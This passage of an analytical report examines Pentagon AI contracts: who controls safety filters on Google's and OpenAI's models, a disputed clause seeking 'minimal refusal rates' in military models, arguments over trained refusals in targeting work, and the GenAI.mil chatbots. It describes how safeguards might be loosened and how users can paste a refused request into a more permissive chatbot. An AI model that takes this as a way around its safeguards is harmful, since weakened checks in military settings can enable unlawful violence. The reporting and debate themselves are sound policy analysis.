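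That evidence is thin for both companies. OpenAI's "full discretion" comes from its own favourable commentary on the contract, not from the clauses it quoted, and Bullock warned that other parts of the contract may undermine its assurances. The evidence on Google's deal comes from press reports. In practice, OpenAI might also loosen a filter when a large customer asks. The difference would matter mainly in a serious disagreement, when Google would have to break its contract to keep a filter and OpenAI, if its account is accurate, would not.

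OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the Pentagon did so, Google could have kept control of its safeguards but chose not to. If it didn't, OpenAI got better terms than a much larger competitor, perhaps because it signed on the day the Pentagon lost Anthropic. Neither company has explained why their terms differ.

### Eight suppliers and no published terms

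On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for Secret data, and "Impact Level 7", which is above DISA's published scale. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in a letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had said the agreements permitted "lawful operational use" but had given almost no other details (Warren 2026).

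Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle sell cloud platforms, so a lawful-use clause in their agreements could affect the platforms' own filters. The Pentagon could argue that, by accepting lawful operational use, Microsoft gave up its right to approve or reject requests to turn filters off in classified work. Microsoft could answer that its approval process is a technical control and doesn't restrict what the Pentagon may do. Amazon has less to dispute because Bedrock normally has no content filter until the customer adds one.

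Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements by July 20. She also asked whether the terms were identical and whether OpenAI's contract still had its February 28 wording. Her question about guardrails covered only mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could have answered it fully without mentioning who may adjust a filter, although the contracts would show that.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

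The classified agreements grew out of prototype contracts that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the paperwork under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which hosts the released documents online. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

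One of the documents, P00003, is an expanded version of OpenAI's contract. The work it requires from OpenAI includes "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines Mission Models as versions built for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

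This wording is about the model itself, whereas Google's reported clause is about settings. "Refinement" most likely means further training, which would change the refusals built into the weights. The unredacted text gives no target refusal rate and doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing. "Minimal" could mean as few refusals as training can achieve, or as few as OpenAI considers safe. Had OpenAI signed this wording, the two sides could still have disagreed over whether a model that refused one request in ten met it.

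A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, signed contracts, not drafts, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft.

The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer who represents the Pentagon in the case whether the document with the refusal clause was part of the final agreement. The lawyer said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

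Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Michael's office, then told The Intercept that the document might be a draft, but that he wasn't sure what it was. He promised to explain fully how the Pentagon had come to release it, but later stopped responding. Days afterwards, the government's lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but couldn't say when.

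OpenAI's denial was firmer. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language in an earlier draft but agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. He said OpenAI "has never agreed" to such a requirement. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase doesn't appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Neither spokesperson gave The Intercept the final text.

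The February 27 version, which extended the deal to classified networks, has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the Pentagon redacted everything under it.

### Whether OpenAI agreed to it

OpenAI's denial confirms that the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. Only OpenAI's answer is in dispute.

The signed page of February 6 is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it refers to P00003, and a draft and a final version could both carry that number. OpenAI may have signed a version that no longer contained the clause. The lawyer's first confirmation may not add much either, if the lawyer relied on the same Pentagon files the document came from. Still, the government's account can be true only if its records officers selected a draft in response to a request that excluded drafts, and its lawyer then vouched for it. That is possible in a release of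 400 pages. The Pentagon could clear up the matter by releasing the right page, but it doesn't seem to have done so by early December 2026.

OpenAI's denial is also stronger than Bliss's. Bliss's statement would be true even if OpenAI had signed the clause on February 6, as long as a later version replaced it. OpenAI's statement covers every version, and a later release could easily prove it false, so the company took a risk in making it. On balance, it's somewhat more likely that the final P00003 didn't contain the phrase.

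The dispute over the phrase may matter less than the fact that OpenAI's contract still had a section on refining Mission Models on February 27. That section may describe fewer refusals in different words. Evans said that OpenAI's tools support legitimate national security work while refusing uses that cross its public red lines, but a model could do that and still refuse very little else.

OpenAI also wrote in February that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. A model with few refusals would fit that promise if OpenAI does not count trained refusals as a key safeguard. OpenAI could train a model to answer almost any question about air strikes and rely on its classifiers to enforce the red lines. That would be the opposite of Claude Gov, where only the model's own refusals can stop a request.

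The February 27 version provides for OpenAI engineers to work within the military, including at combatant commands, and help government employees install and use the system. OpenAI had presented its cleared staff as one of its safeguards, but the unredacted text describes technical support. Any power to check for misuse is presumably in a section headed "System Oversight", which the Pentagon also redacted in full.

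The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements, the documents most likely to contain the exact wording of Google's clause on safety settings.

### The case for and against minimal refusals

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the P00003 language. She told The Intercept that the phrase probably means a model with "little or no safeguards". She also worried that private companies now make decisions in warfare that are the duty of states, including which guardrails should constrain a military.

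The best reply to her first objection is that refusals designed for the public are a poor safeguard for soldiers. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. That's sensible when the user is an anonymous member of the public, but a military targeting team has legal advisers and a chain of command, and choosing targets is its job. A model like OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which refused 95% of the veterans' questions, would be close to useless to such a team.

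Refusals can be dangerous. An officer who relies on a model to summarize incoming reports may have little time to find an alternative if it refuses. Removing the model's refusals also needn't remove the classifiers around it, the records of who asked what, or the people who have to approve a strike.

Khlaaf's objection is stronger if those other safeguards are weak, but outsiders can't tell whether they are because the Pentagon redacted the relevant section. A model that rarely refuses is as useful to a soldier planning a massacre as to one planning a lawful raid. Existing trained refusals probably don't distinguish between the two very well either, but they offer some crude protection that the Pentagon would be giving up, and it should be able to say what would replace them.

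Her second objection is close to the Pentagon's own position, since Hegseth also says that technology executives shouldn't decide what the armed forces may do. She wants safeguards on the model but doesn't want the company to choose them. Her two objections are consistent if the government sets the limits and tests the models properly. In 2025 she argued that the tests behind the four prototype contracts were much too quick and that commercial models would probably miss the usual standards for critical military systems, according to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. She noted that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing.

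Fewer refusals would partly meet the second objection, because OpenAI's trainers would be making fewer decisions about military work. They would still have to decide which refusals to keep, unless someone with public authority decided for them. No law bans the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren noted, and in late April Axios described Congress as far from passing any limits on military AI.

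The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed one possible public limit, a "five-second rule". It is meant to give the human operator of an AI weapon at least a few seconds to think, so that approval doesn't become a rubber stamp. The rule would apply whichever model the Pentagon used and however often the model refused.

### Three chatbots on GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff will encounter these models on GenAI.mil, which is for unclassified work and opened on December 9, 2025 with a government version of Gemini. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon began adding two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, in April 2026. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government followed on August 31. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has authorised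 all three products at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data.

The public descriptions of ChatGPT Mil are about protecting data and don't mention changing what the model will answer. A defence official said that its makers engineered it "to be separate from the commercial model" because staff can't put controlled information into a commercial service, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A former official described the approval process for models on the platform, in which DISA builds the environment and the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

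Officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they don't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. They expect people to use ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration, so the demand for minimal refusals is less pressing there. Some demand remains because even routine requests, such as a supply officer asking for a delivery schedule for artillery shells, can contain words that a filter or a cautious model may react to.

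OpenAI says in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its models on GenAI.mil have safeguards "at the model and platform level", which suggests both trained refusals and some kind of filter around the model. It adds that these safeguards are "supporting all lawful uses". This is probably a general statement of support for the Pentagon's standard rather than a promise never to block a lawful request, since no existing filter could keep such a promise.

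None of the companies has published its filter settings for GenAI.mil, and ordinary users probably can't change them. On Google's commercial service, programmers set Gemini's filters in each request they send through the programming interface. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's complaint that GenAI.mil doesn't offer that interface. The Pentagon office that runs the platform and its suppliers therefore presumably choose the settings for everybody. A military criminal investigator reviewing death threats may get the same filter as a clerk filling in travel forms.

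Users have a little control over ChatGPT Mil's instructions because they can build custom GPTs, which are saved versions of the chatbot with their own standing instructions. An investigator could use one to tell the model that the work is official. But when Weidener and colleagues tried something similar with biology prompts, telling a strict model about the user's credentials barely reduced its refusals.

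Trying another model may work better. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* points out that staff can now get a first, second and third opinion. One commercial version of Grok answered more than half of the veterans' questions, while GPT-5.2 answered almost none. If the government versions differ nearly as much, the most permissive of the three chatbots will in effect set the limit for everyone on the platform, because users can paste a refused request into another one.

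That could well be Grok, which also has the most troubled public record on filtering. Hegseth announced in January that it would join the Pentagon's network, days after the public version drew an international outcry for making sexualised fake images of real people (Michigan Public, *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*, 2026). Neither the Pentagon nor the supplier, Starshield AI, has said how the filters on Grok for Government differ from the public ones.

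Refusals don't seem to be the main complaint so far. One official told Vincent that they could do as much work in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as inbox access. This is only one person's experience, from soon after two of the three chatbots arrived.

### Classified networks after Claude

Classified networks handle the military operations that GenAI.mil is supposed to avoid, and Claude was the first choice there until the break with Anthropic. Replacing it took months. In March, after Hegseth's ban, US Central Command still used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian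 schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. That is consistent with Anthropic's statements in court that it can't see what its models do on these networks.

On September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven, a system now run by Palantir, had moved months earlier. Two weeks after Michael's statement, an appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply risk, so the Pentagon had no legal reason to reverse the move.

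Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to present the replacement as an improvement. He gave no figures and didn't mention refusals.

If Michael is right that Maven's users preferred OpenAI's model, OpenAI has probably reduced refusals for classified work in some way, whatever its contract requires. In the spring's tests, the commercial GPT-5.2 refused more than twice as many of the veterans' questions as Claude Opus 4.5 did, and the Pentagon had been using the more permissive Claude Gov. If OpenAI had installed its commercial model unchanged, Maven's users should have run into many more refusals than before and would be unlikely to have preferred it. Alternatively, the newer models may refuse less everywhere, or Maven's users may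 ask milder questions than the veterans did.

Vincent's article also refers to "military-tuned" frontier models, which seems to describe the versions on GenAI.mil, so it isn't evidence that anyone has retrained the classified models. There is equally little public information about who sets the classified filters. Google reportedly has to change its settings on request, while OpenAI says it decides for itself. For Grok, the only public information is that xAI has accepted lawful use.

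Michael defended the change mainly by arguing that the Pentagon should never have depended on a single model, even without the dispute, because, he said, the industry's leader changes every month and perhaps every week. Having several suppliers also weakens each one's control over its safeguards. Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations about "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report that Warren cites. OpenAI faces a milder version of the same pressure. If its classifiers block work that Google will let Gemini do on request, the Pentagon can send that work to Gemini without challenging OpenAI's "full discretion".
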